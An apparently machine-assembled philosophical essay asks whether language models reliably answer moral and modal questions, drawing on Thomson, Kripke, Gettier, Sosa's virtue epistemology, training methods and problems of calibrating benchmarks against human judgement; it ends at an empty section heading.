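# Are language models reliable judges of moral and modal questions?

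## What are normative and modal questions, and how does a language model come to answer them?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are its best-known use. People ask them for recipes, computer code and help with letters, and they also ask for verdicts on matters that nobody can look up or measure. A user might type any of these:

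- May a surgeon kill one healthy patient if his organs would save five others?
- Could water have lacked hydrogen?
- If someone has good reasons for a belief, and the belief is true, but only by luck, does that person know it?

A current model will answer these questions fluently within seconds. It is harder to judge whether the answers are good, partly because of the questions themselves and partly because of how the model arrives at its answers.

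### Why observation does not settle them

Normative questions concern what people ought to do or believe, or what is right, good or justified. The surgeon question is normative because it concerns what someone ought to do. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) describes the case in *The Trolley Problem*. Five patients will die today unless two get a lung each, two get a kidney each and one gets a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him to donate his organs, and he declines. Everybody Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate. Yet everybody she asked about a runaway trolley said that its driver may steer it away from five workmen and onto one. Both actions would kill one person and save five, so the number of deaths does not explain why people judged them differently.

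In *Ethics and observation* (1977), Gilbert Harman considers whether more observation could help settle moral questions. He tests the principle that one should always prefer five people alive and one dead to the reverse. An emergency-room case seems to confirm it, since a doctor who can save either one badly injured patient or five others ought to save the five. The organ case seems to refute it. But Harman points out that these cases test the principle only against our feelings about imagined examples, whereas a physicist can also run a real experiment.

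Harman allows that people can, in a sense, observe wrongness. Someone who rounds a corner and sees children set fire to a cat can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. But he thinks moral and scientific observations differ in what explains them. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", a reasonable explanation of that thought includes a real proton. The onlooker's upbringing and moral sensibility, however, seem enough to explain her thought, whether or not the act really was wrong. If the children burn the cat precisely because it is wrong, Harman says, their belief that it is wrong explains what they do without any need for the wrongness itself. Some philosophers reject this contrast, as he acknowledges, but even they would be unlikely to try to settle the surgeon question by watching more operations.

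The contrast gives some support to nihilism, the view that there are no moral facts or truths. But Harman finds a gap in the argument, because people can gather evidence for claims about the average American even though those claims never explain what anyone observes about a particular American. If nihilism is true, no moral answer from a person or a machine is correct in the way that an answer in chemistry is. Asking whether models answer moral questions reliably assumes that some moral answers are correct.

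The water question is modal because it concerns what is possible, impossible or necessary. Questions about what would have happened, had things gone differently, are modal too. Many modal questions are ordinary. *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of whether a beach umbrella and a beach chair both fit in the boot of a car. The obvious way to find out is to try, which works because whatever actually happens is possible. But trying can't directly answer questions about possibilities that never come about, and it can't by itself show that something must be so. For example, chemistry shows that water contains hydrogen, but not that it had to.

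Saul Kripke proposed that we know some necessary truths partly through observation and partly through philosophical analysis. Astronomers discovered that Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are one planet, Venus. Philosophical analysis adds that if Hesperus is Phosphorus, then it is necessarily so. Together these premises imply that Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus, which nobody could have known without studying the sky. The same pattern fits water. Chemistry shows that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and the conditional would be that if it does, it does so necessarily. No experiment tests this conditional, but anyone who accepts it along with the chemistry has to answer that water could not have lacked hydrogen, however easy it is to imagine otherwise.

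The word "could" is also ambiguous. On the usual definitions, something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature, and metaphysically possible if it is true in at least one possible world, meaning some way the world might have been. Logic alone does not rule out water without hydrogen, so "yes" is a defensible answer if the question is about logical possibility, though on Kripke's view it is a mistake if the question is about metaphysical possibility. Philosophers also dispute these distinctions. Sydney Shoemaker holds that metaphysical possibility coincides with physical possibility, and Graham Priest questions whether metaphysical necessity is a separate notion.

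The question about luck goes back to Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but Gettier concludes that it isn't knowledge. Whether Smith knows is an epistemic question, a question about knowledge, and it counts as normative because it depends on what a person is justified in believing. A. J. Ayer's definition of knowledge, one of those Gettier attacks, requires that the person have "the right to be sure".

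Counting coins and waiting for the appointment would settle every other fact in Smith's story. But people do not seem to use their senses to tell whether an imagined case is one of knowledge or of right action, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) makes about philosophical cases generally. They consider the description and see which verdict seems true. Philosophers then use the verdicts as evidence against general theories. The surgeon case counts against the theory that an act is right if and only if it maximises well-being, and Smith's coins count against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch disagree with this account of philosophical practice. They read the famous discussions as resting on arguments rather than on such verdicts.

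### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Training adjusts these weights. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe two stages of training, pretraining and post-training.

For pretraining, developers gather a very large body of text and code, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles. They remove menus, duplicates and other junk, and cut the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then has one task: given the tokens so far, assign a probability to every token that might come next. After "To be or not to", most of the probability should go to "be". Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the aim as a sum over all the tokens u in a text, which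 training makes as large as possible:

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here Θ stands for the weights and k for the number of earlier tokens the network takes into account. Each term increases with the probability the network gives to the token the writer used. The formula includes no measure of truth, so a false sentence counts as much as a true one, except that developers give extra weight to sources they trust, such as books and Wikipedia.

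The Pile, one published collection of training data, includes philosophy texts alongside medical papers and computer code. Famous cases such as Thomson's and Gettier's also appear in textbooks, lecture notes and online arguments. A network that predicts such text well will presumably give a high probability to "no" after a description of the surgeon case, because most writers give that answer.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given the surgeon question, it might answer, or it might add more questions as if it were continuing an ethics exam. To make the model usable, developers post-train it, starting with example prompts paired with suitable responses. Then they typically ask people to rank alternative responses, train a second model to predict the rankings, and use that model's scores as a reward for adjusting the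 original one. Sometimes another AI system provides the rankings instead. Developers may also write a set of principles, called a "constitution", that the responses should follow.

Training can be stricter in mathematics and programming, where a program marks each answer right (+1) or wrong (−1) and the model is trained on those marks. No such program exists for the question about the surgeon. Post-training shapes moral answers using what raters preferred or what the developer wrote down, and raters may prefer an answer because it is correct or because it is cautious and well put. Training on checkable tasks might still improve moral answers if the habits of reasoning carry over, but this needs to be tested.

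When a user types a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer. They generate this reasoning in the same way, and it becomes part of the text from which they compute the verdict. If it includes the words "the young man refused", for example, those words can affect what follows. Developers encourage such reasoning with worked examples and with tasks whose answers can be checked. Longer reasoning takes more computing time and may produce a better answer.

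The common label "text-trained" is a simplification, because many current models also take in images. Van Duijn and colleagues use "large language model" broadly enough to cover networks that process pictures, code and commands to other software. A model that runs code and receives an error message gets a kind of feedback from the world, though mostly as text. That feedback changes the model's weights only if developers use the record for further training. It is not obvious that any of this helps a model judge the surgeon's case. A photograph of the operation shows the incision but not its wrongness, and Harman argued that people cannot see the wrongness either.

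### Performance and competence

Training a language model to predict words does not mean that it can only predict words, or that it cannot judge anything. Millière and Buckner call this mistaken inference the redescription fallacy. It leaves out post-training, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. A network that learned only to predict text may, for example, end up able to translate between languages. Inferring good judgement from good answers is no safer.

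Performance is what a person or system actually answers on given occasions, while competence is the underlying ability. If Anna memorizes the answers to a multiplication test and Ben works them out, both can get full marks, but only Ben has shown that he can multiply. A new test with different numbers would reveal the difference. A low score doesn't prove a lack of competence either, because Ben might do badly when he has a headache or the questions are badly worded.

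The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's linguistics, where competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance is the use of that knowledge in concrete situations. Julia Haas and colleagues start from it in their 2026 road map for testing moral competence in language models, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses. Some writers use "moral competence" in a stronger sense that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, current models do not have moral competence in that sense. Telling true moral statements from false ones is a narrower ability, since a person could judge the surgeon case correctly without caring about it at all.

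Suppose a model answers that the surgeon may not operate. We can't tell from the answer alone how the model arrived at it. The model may be repeating discussions of Thomson's article from its training text. It may be following a crude rule, such as rejecting any proposal that involves killing. That rule gives the expected verdict on the surgeon but the wrong one on the trolley driver, according to everyone Thomson asked. Or training may have given the model a real ability to pick out what matters in a case.

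Van Duijn and colleagues make this point with a test from child psychology. Someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away, and the model is asked where Maxi will look for it. It can answer correctly by keeping track of what Maxi believes, by reproducing an answer from its training data, or by relying on some surface cue. Changing the story, say by giving the cupboards transparent doors, narrows the possible explanations, but the evidence is still indirect. A teacher can normally trust Ben's score because few pupils see the answers beforehand. A model's training data, which can run to trillions of words, contains a great many answers, so a correct reply to a famous question is much weaker evidence of ability.

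Haas and colleagues call the moral version of this worry the "facsimile problem". As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises it, a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning with no stable commitments underneath. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues likewise object that existing tests concentrate on predicting verdicts and neglect the reasoning. How a model reaches its answers matters even to someone who only wants right ones, partly because nobody can test it in advance on every case it will meet. A University of Alabama at Birmingham article about the road map gives the example of allocating organ transplants. The researchers claim there that proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will go on performing well at scale.

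Anna and Ben's teacher has an answer key, but there is no agreed key for the surgeon, the water and Smith's coins, which makes it hard even to say how often a model is right. We can ask whether models' answers to normative and modal questions are reliable, meaning that a large share of them are correct in stated conditions. We can separately ask whether the answers have the right kind of source to give knowledge. Anna was perfectly reliable on that one test but still could not multiply, and Smith's belief was true but was not knowledge. For knowledge, the philosopher Ernest Sosa requires a competence, roughly a subject's disposition to tell true from false within some set of propositions, mostly accurately in normal conditions. Since a language model learned from human writing, whether its answers have the right kind of source depends a good deal on whether such learning amounts to taking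 other people's word for things.

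## What does it take to have a competence for telling true from false?

A philosopher who argues from premises to a conclusion needs a reason to accept the premises, and if that reason is another argument, its premises need a reason too. Ichikawa and Jarvis begin *Hybrid Virtue Epistemology and the A Priori* with this problem and note that the traditional solution is to start from intuition. The verdict that the surgeon may not operate seems to be such a starting point.

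Sosa (2007), in *Intuitions*, defends the use of such verdicts in philosophy, provided they come from a competence. Ichikawa (2011), in *Virtue, Intuition, and Philosophical Methodology*, explains the general idea with Sosa's comparison of a believer to an archer. A good archer tends to hit the target, but a skilful shot can miss because of a gust of wind, and a clumsy one can hit by luck. A shot can even be skilful and still hit by luck, if one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa thinks Smith's belief about the ten coins is like that last shot. Smith reasoned well and reached a truth, but his good reasoning doesn't explain why he got it right.

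### The definition

The course handout *A Virtue-Based Account of Intuitions* (2007) condenses Sosa's account into one definition. A subject S rationally intuits a proposition p if and only if p belongs to some set F of sufficiently similar propositions, all of them either necessarily true or necessarily false, such that:

- (a) S feels an intuitive attraction to assent to p;
- (b) S has a competence to tell the true propositions in F from the false ones on the basis of understanding alone;
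- (c) the competence in (b) explains the attraction in (a).

An attraction to assent is weaker than a belief. Boghossian (2009), in *Virtuous intuitions*, knows that there are no more whole numbers than even numbers, because every whole number pairs off with its double. It still seems to him that there must be more whole numbers, though he doesn't believe it. Sosa counts such an attraction as intuitive when it comes from merely considering the proposition, consciously and with understanding. A model that gives "no" a probability of 0.9 after the surgeon question has something a little like an attraction to an answer. But Sosa's definition requires conscious consideration, and the probability does not show that the model is conscious of anything.

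A competence is a disposition to tell the true from the false that meets two requirements. First, its basis must lie in the subject. A waiter who repeats what a wine expert tells him through an earpiece will say true things about the wine, but the ability belongs to the expert. Similarly, if a chatbot searches the web for what philosophers have said about the surgeon and passes on the majority view, the ability isn't the chatbot's, unless one counts the search engine as part of the system. Second, the disposition must produce mostly accurate results in suitably normal conditions. A subject can therefore have a competence and still make some mistakes, or be in conditions where the competence doesn't show. Someone with good eyesight, for example, still has the competence to tell red from green while she stands in a dark room.

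"Understanding alone" excludes introspection, perception, memory, testimony and inference, except where S needed them to understand p in the first place. People have to learn the word "surgeon" from others, for example, and to judge Thomson's case they have to remember how the story began. Sosa allows both. But if someone answers "no" because her ethics lecturer said so, she relies on testimony beyond what she needed to understand the question, so she has no intuition in his sense. It is hard to say how this applies to a system that learned everything from other people's writing. The exclusion of inference also affects current models, since many of them write out several paragraphs of reasoning before they answer. A verdict reached this way looks like the result of inference. It could still be knowledge, but any intuitions would have to come earlier, in the judgements from which the reasoning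 starts.

Clause (c) deals with the archer's lucky arrow. Suppose Ben can multiply, but he has already seen the answer to one test question and writes it down from memory. He has the competence, but it does not explain that answer. Likewise, a model with the ability to judge new cases might answer Thomson's famous case from its training data.

### Accuracy and discrimination

The word "discriminate" matters in clause (b) because a model that accepts every statement can be as accurate as one that can usually tell true statements from false ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 statements are true and 20 are false. Model A accepts all 100, so it is right about the 80 true ones. Model B accepts 64 of the true statements and 4 of the false ones and rejects the rest, so it is right about 64 truths and 16 falsehoods. Both models score 80%.

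The hit rate is the share of true statements a model accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false statements it accepts. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives a rough measure of how much the model's answers depend on whether the statement is true.

| | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
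| Model A | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Model B | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Model A would have given the same answers if all 100 statements had been false. Only B discriminates. If t is the share of true statements in the test, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

accuracy = t × H + (1 − t) × (1 − F)

For model A this equals t, so its score is just the fraction of true statements the examiner included. It would score 50% if half the statements were true and 20% if a fifth were. Model B scores 80% on all three tests.

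Sosa's definition requires that the subject discriminate and that the results be mostly right, so discrimination alone is not enough for a competence either. A very cautious model might accept 30% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones. The difference is 0.2, so its answers carry some information. But on the original 100 statements it would be right about only 24 truths and 18 falsehoods, or 42 in all, which is fewer than half.

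### Which moral verdicts fit

Sosa restricts rational intuition to propositions that are necessarily true or necessarily false. People also have intuitions about contingent matters, those that could have turned out otherwise, but he doesn't count these as rational intuitions. According to the handout, he has no deep reason for this restriction. Boghossian finds it puzzling because Sosa's theory looked like a general theory of knowledge without observation.

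Some moral claims fit it well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "Torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong" as an example of an intuition, and if that claim is true at all, it is hard to see how it could have been false. Most moral questions that people ask a chatbot are different. Whether someone's mother should move into a care home depends on her health, her wishes and the quality of the home, and no one can learn these facts just by understanding the question.

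We can split such a verdict in two, much as Kripke split the claim about water. The first part describes the facts, which somebody has to find out by looking or asking. The second is the conditional that if the facts are as described, she should move. Many philosophers hold that two situations can't differ in what is right without differing in some other way. If they are correct, and the description includes everything that matters, the conditional is necessarily true or necessarily false, and it can belong to Sosa's set.

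Thomson's case already has this form, since people can judge it from the description alone. But her short description leaves open, for instance, what would happen if the public found out, while the encyclopedia's retelling has the surgeon operate in secret. If some detail consistent with the story would reverse the verdict, the verdict on the story as told is not a necessary truth, even if nearly everyone is right to accept it.

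Understanding a necessary truth isn't always enough to tell that it's true. On Kripke's view, "water contains hydrogen" is necessarily true, but no one could discover it just by understanding the sentence. Only the conditional in his argument might be both necessary and discoverable that way. So answering the water question correctly also takes some knowledge of chemistry.

### Two accounts that Sosa rejects

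A more familiar view, the perceptual model, treats intuition as similar to sight. When someone sees a table, the table causes a visual experience, which gives her a reason to believe that a table is there. The experience needs no justification of its own, because experiences can't be reasonable or unreasonable. Similarly, on this model, if it seems to her that the trolley driver is permitted to turn, that seeming gives her a reason to believe that he is, and it needs no justification of its own.

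Sosa objects that an intuition *can* be unreasonable, because it is an attraction to a claim and can be too strong or too weak. Someone who grew up among prejudiced people may feel drawn to a prejudiced claim as soon as she considers it. Her intuition therefore can't be an experience that justifies without needing justification. He also finds no state between considering a proposition and feeling drawn to it that would correspond to visual experience. And the fact that 1 + 1 = 2 doesn't cause anything, unlike the sun, which causes the experience of a sunny day.

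These arguments vary in strength. Ichikawa thinks that Sosa mostly asserts, rather than argues, that there is no extra state, but that the point about causes does count against the perceptual model. Boghossian is not persuaded by the point about prejudice, because a biased theory can also influence what people see. Ichikawa adds that a person in a dark room has no reason to believe the walls are red, and there is nothing wrong with her. But a person who considers 2 + 2 = 4 and has no sense that it is true still ought to believe it, and the missing experience counts against her.

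Sosa takes the alternative from Descartes. When someone is in pain, the pain itself seems to prompt her judgement that she is in pain, without any appearance in between. The Cartesian model extends this to simple truths of arithmetic and logic. Someone feels drawn to accept that 1 + 1 = 2 because she understands the proposition and it is true. On this model an intuition can never be false, because the truth of the proposition is part of what explains the attraction to it.

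Sosa's counterexamples are paradoxes, such as the one about baldness. A man with no hairs on his head is bald. Adding a single hair never makes a bald man not bald. Yet a man with a full head of hair is not bald. All three claims seem true, but at least one must be false, because adding hairs one at a time eventually gives the bald man a full head of hair. Sosa thinks a person who hasn't yet worked this out is justified in accepting each claim. So at least one false intuition justifies belief just as the true ones do. The Cartesian model also doesn't specify which truths attract assent, and plainly most don't.

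If false intuitions can justify beliefs, we need to explain why the intuition behind a fallacy doesn't. Suppose someone reasons that if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained. This is a fallacy, since a water main may have burst, but it presumably felt right to him. Sosa answers by separating faults that belong to the reasoner from faults that don't. Carelessness, inattention and haste belong to the reasoner, much as ignoring poor light is the fault of the person looking. The attraction of a paradox may instead come from "our basic make-up, shared among humans generally", which serves people well in ordinary life.

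Ichikawa doubts that this distinction works. The wet-street fallacy may also be part of the human make-up, since it resembles the useful habit of taking a successful prediction as support for a theory. He imagines a being far more rational than any of us, who sees people taken in by the paradox as we see people who commit the fallacy. She would consider both defective, one slightly more than the other, and it is hard to see how Sosa could answer her. Sosa's distinction is even harder to apply to a language model, which doesn't have a human make-up but learned from people who do. The model might well be disposed to accept the claim about single hairs for that reason, and knowing that humans generally share this disposition would not tell us whether the fault is the model's own.

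### How could understanding be enough?

Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two prime numbers. It is easy to understand, and it is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but nobody can tell which just by understanding it. Boghossian uses this example to ask why understanding should give anyone a reliable ability to judge *other* necessary propositions. Without an explanation, he says, Sosa may have used one mystery to explain another.

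In some cases, understanding a word could explain how we reach the right answer. If someone did not find it obvious that a square has four sides, we would doubt that he knew what a square was, because having that intuition is part of understanding the word. In *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, Boghossian describes several years of his own work on the related idea that some propositions are "epistemically analytic", so that a person can justifiably believe them merely because she understands them.

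Sosa answered his critics in *Replies to commentators on A Virtue Epistemology* (2009), but Boghossian (2016), in *Intuitions and the Understanding*, still concludes that understanding isn't enough to explain this competence. One of his examples is that nothing can be red and green all over at once. A person can have either colour concept without the other, so neither concept contains the exclusion. Having both concepts seems to be no more than having each, so some further insight is needed to see that the colours exclude each other.

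Boghossian's other example is morality. In a variant of the trolley case, someone could save five people by throwing a fat man off a bridge. Many people judge this wrong. A person who disagreed might be making a terrible mistake, but not about what "wrong" or "bridge" means. Boghossian connects this with G. E. Moore's open question argument. We can sensibly ask whether a concept of good on which the good always maximises happiness is the correct one, but we can't sensibly ask the same about a concept of a square on which squares have four sides.

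This objection matters more than the one about Goldbach. A missing explanation does not show that an ability is missing. Ichikawa mentions that baseball outfielders judge at once which way to run for a catch, though few could say how they know. If Boghossian is right about morality, however, moral verdicts rest on something besides understanding, and *people* fail clause (b) when they judge the fat man's case. A model's failure on the same clause would then not show that it was any worse than we are. Defenders of Sosa could reply that understanding a moral concept well involves more than knowing how to use the word, but they would have to say what more, and Boghossian complains that Sosa says very little about what understanding is.

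Boghossian proposes that if something seems true to a person, she has some reason to believe it, and that she has a strong reason if it seems *obviously* true. He doesn't think her justification comes from reliability, but he accepts that evidence of unreliability would undermine it. To show that reliable intuitions are possible, he suggests that evolution may have favoured creatures who judged correctly what follows from what. A model's counterpart to evolution would be its training. This explanation works fairly well for mathematics, where training can reward answers for being correct, and less well for morality, where it can't. The evolutionary explanation may have the same gap, since it is much less clear that correct moral judgement helped anyone leave descendants.

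### Is this only reliabilism?

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. The handout considers the objection that Sosa's account is really a form of reliabilism and dismisses scepticism too easily, because it says that intuitions justify beliefs if they are mostly true but gives us no reason to think that they are. The handout replies on Sosa's behalf that this is just the right sort of answer. Whether a faculty is reliable is a separate question from how we discover that it is, just as a person can have a good memory without having proved it.

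Robert Cummins objects that we cannot check our intuitions against the truths of logic or philosophy, because we have no independent access to those truths. Sosa replies, in a passage that Ichikawa quotes, that the same is true of memory and perception, since we cannot defend either without relying on it somewhere. Miščević, in *Intuitions*, stresses that Sosa's epistemology has a second level above basic competence. This is reflective knowledge, in which a person endorses the reliability of her own sources from a wider perspective. This second level takes Sosa some way beyond plain reliabilism, although the basic level looks very much like it.

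The comparison with memory does more to defend trust in people's judgments than trust in a model's. We can't stop using our memories while we wait for proof that they work, but we can decline to ask a chatbot about ethics. Sosa also accepts that prejudice and rational intuition may feel the same. He thinks this is no special problem for intuition, because misleading memories feel like good ones too. But it does mean that confidence is poor evidence of competence, so when a model fluently asserts that something is clearly wrong, its confidence should count for no more than a bigot's.

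Boghossian thinks the reliabilist is wrong to require that a capacity be shown reliable before its verdicts are used. Philosophers could not use their intuitions as data if they first had to establish which ones came from a reliable capacity, because establishing that would require already knowing the answers. He would therefore let a suitable subject's intuition count as some evidence before anyone has checked her record. This seems fair for a person who has lived among others and plainly understands the case, but with a new model, the dispute is about whether it is a suitable subject.

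Ichikawa and Jarvis raise a problem for accounts built on competences. They describe Jack, who has paid a man with excellent credentials to build a time machine so that he can go back and change the past so he never failed an exam. Jack knows that salesmen exaggerate, so he neither believes nor disbelieves that he will change the past. They think the plan is incoherent and that a fully rational person would reject it. But Jack isn't capable of seeing this, and given his limits, waiting to see is the best he can do. He lacks the relevant competence altogether, so an account built on competences can't say that one of his has failed, and it has trouble explaining what is wrong with him. Similarly, it may be sensible for a model that judges moral questions badly to decline to take sides on them, but there may still be an answer it ought to have given.

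### Reliable about what?

A competence is always relative to some set of propositions, and the same verdict belongs to many sets. This is the generality problem, which philosophers first raised against reliabilism because how reliable a process is depends on how broadly one describes it. The handout has only a bracketed placeholder for a failed attempt at a solution where Sosa's reply should be.

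Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no moral questions, 100 of which come from textbooks. It gets 95 of the textbook questions right and 495 of the other 900. Its accuracy is 95% on textbook questions, 59% on all the moral questions, and 55% on those outside the textbooks, which is not much better than tossing a coin. Now the model says that the surgeon may not operate. A reliable disposition produced that answer if the relevant set is textbook questions, but it is hard to say that if the relevant set is all moral questions, even though the answer and the model are the same. One could also narrow the set to the surgeon question alone, on which the model is perfect, or widen it to everything anybody might ask.

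Sosa requires the propositions in the set to be "sufficiently similar", which rules out some of this, but he needs to say in what respect. Similarity of subject matter seems the natural choice. By that standard, it is irrelevant whether a question has appeared in a textbook, since that makes no difference to whether the surgeon may operate. Yet it may make a great difference to how a model gets its answer, so sorting questions this way picks out a real pattern in the model's judgments, though it would be silly for a human judge. A user whose problem no textbook has discussed should care about the 55%.

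Ichikawa raises the same problem about the step from intuition to belief. Sosa holds that a faulty intuition can't justify a belief based on it. But suppose a woman believes whatever she finds intuitive, and most of her intuitions are true. Her habit, described that way, is fairly reliable, so even a belief based on one of her few bad intuitions comes from a good habit. The habit is a poor one if we describe it more narrowly, as trusting intuitions of that bad kind.

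### Rival accounts, and what they would ask of a machine

George Bealer, Elijah Chudnoff and John Bengson all take an intuition to be a conscious state of its own kind, distinct from believing and from being inclined to believe. Bealer describes a student first meeting one of De Morgan's laws, that "not both p and q" is equivalent to "not p or not q". At first the law seems neither true nor false to the student, then after a moment it just seems true. For Chudnoff and Bengson, an intuition presents its content to the person as true. Bealer adds that the intuitions philosophers rely on present their content as *necessary*, unlike a physicist's hunch about a thought experiment.

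On any of these views, a machine has no intuitions unless it is conscious, however good its answers are. Asking the machine whether it has intuitions wouldn't help much, because its training text includes many descriptions of how things seem to people. The evidence is disputed even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Timothy Williamson, who says that when he considers Gettier's example, he finds in himself no intellectual seeming beyond a conscious inclination to believe.

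On Kirk Ludwig's account, which doesn't mention seemings, a person has an intuition when she forms a belief solely on the basis of her competence with the concepts in it. A machine would then need beliefs and a grasp of the concepts, and its answer would have to come from that grasp alone, so a verdict it had picked up from Thomson's readers would not count. The encyclopedia points out that Ludwig's account may also make intuitions infallible, provided the concepts involve no contradiction. Any false verdict would then show that something other than conceptual competence had influenced it. The account also fits paradoxes badly, since people who no longer believe the claim about single hairs still find it intuitive.

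Sosa's full definition is nearly as demanding as Bealer's because clause (a) requires a conscious attraction, but his definition of a competence is less demanding. Ichikawa suggests that Sosa should leave intuitions out of his account of justification and say simply that a judgement is justified if a competence produced it. Intuitions would then matter only because they affect how people are disposed to judge. Ichikawa allows for someone whose intuitions on some subject are reliably wrong, who knows this, and who judges well by going against them. A machine could satisfy this version without being conscious, but it would need to make judgements and have within itself a disposition to get them mostly right.

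## How can reliability be tested without an agreed answer key?

Calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with values known from another source, as when someone checks a bathroom scale with a known weight. Robert Cummins (1998) argues in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* that philosophers can't calibrate their intuitions. If he is right, it is hard to see how anyone could calibrate a model's verdicts.

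Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, sets out the argument. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. The proper response was to point it at things of known size, shape and colour and see what distortions it introduced. A similar test of moral intuition would need a list of questions with correct answers, and Cummins sets four conditions on the list:

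- It must concern the right subject matter.
- It can't come from the intuitions under test.
- It can't come from any other source that itself needs calibrating, such as the intuitions of experts.
- It can't consist of cases on which everyone already agrees, because then there is no point in giving the test.

The only remaining source for an answer key seems to be a complete and well-supported theory of the subject. But anyone who had a complete theory of morality could use it to decide the surgeon case without relying on intuition. Cummins concludes that intuition is "epistemologically useless", since we can calibrate it only once we have a theory that makes it unnecessary.

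Ernest Sosa's reply was that perception and memory are in the same position. David Sosa (2006), in *Scepticism about intuition*, also doubts that scepticism about intuition is any more reasonable than scepticism about perception, memory or introspection. Irikefe illustrates the comparison with an eye test. An ophthalmologist checks a patient's sight with a chart, but she knows what is on the chart by looking at it. Someone may have tested her eyes too, but that person also relied on eyesight, and so on back to eyes that nobody had tested. By Cummins's third condition, nobody has ever calibrated human vision, yet people still find out from eye tests that they need glasses.

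Brian Weatherson argues that perception divides into kinds, such as sight and touch, which can check one another, while intuition doesn't seem to. Irikefe answers that touch needs checking as much as sight does, so this is like testing one uncalibrated thermometer with another. Touch does need checking, but agreement between uncalibrated instruments is still evidence of accuracy when they work differently. If a mercury thermometer and a platinum one agree day after day, the best explanation is that both are roughly accurate. Two people who grew up with the same moral opinions may agree because of their upbringing, even if those opinions are wrong.

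Even if the comparison with perception succeeds, it only justifies starting from human judgement. A model is more like Galileo's telescope, a new instrument that we can check against the old one. But Edouard Machery points out that Galileo checked his telescope against towers and other objects on earth, not against the moon's mountains, and opponents such as Martin Horky used this gap against him. A tester can likewise check a model on moral questions that almost nobody disputes, though users will often want help with the disputed ones. In *Intuition & Calibration*, Weinberg, Crowley, Gonnerman and colleagues (2012) think Cummins overlooked this kind of extrapolation from cases we can check to cases we can't. They find no good way to calibrate philosophers' intuitions at present but leave open that one may turn up, while Irikefe thinks philosophers can already calibrate them.

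### Agreement with people

The usual substitute for an answer key is human opinion. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid online workers or experts.

Cases on which everyone agrees are more useful for testing a model than Cummins's fourth condition suggests. He had in mind a subject we already know agrees with everyone else, but we don't know that about a new model. If it approved of torturing animals for fun, we would learn something important about its reliability.

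On harder cases, agreement is worth only as much as the judgement of the people who supply the standard. Suppose they are right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the model agrees with them on 90. If the ten disagreements all fall among the people's 20 mistakes, the model is right 90 times. If they all fall among the people's 80 correct answers, it is right only 70 times. In general, if people are right on a share p of the questions and the model agrees with them on a share a, then

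|a + p − 1| ≤ model's accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − p|

Suppose a model is scored by how often it agrees with a group of people who answered 80 out of 100 moral questions correctly. A model that was right every time would agree with them on only 80 questions, so it would score worse than one that had copied all their answers, including the mistakes. For disputed moral questions, nobody knows what share of the people's answers are correct.

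It is also unclear what agreement means when people disagree among themselves. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models with people on real dilemmas and finds that they match where people largely agree, but that the models capture the spread of opinion poorly where people are divided. Taking the majority view as correct can even produce a contradictory key. Imagine three judges considering Tom's promise:

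| | Was Tom's promise valid? | Must people keep every valid promise? | Must Tom keep his? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a model that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself. Snoswell and colleagues cite this kind of result as one reason to stop treating pooled opinion as ground truth.

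Experts know more of the relevant facts and have practice in spotting bad arguments, so a medical ethicist will notice things about the surgeon case that most people miss. But her verdict still needs calibrating, as Cummins said, and if a panel of ethicists splits evenly, agreeing with half of them is very little evidence that a model is reliable. Asking people which answer they prefer is a worse test. According to UAB, recent studies found that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the *New York Times* ethics column. Lazar warns in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that irrelevant features such as length and style often sway such preferences.

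### Logic and consistency

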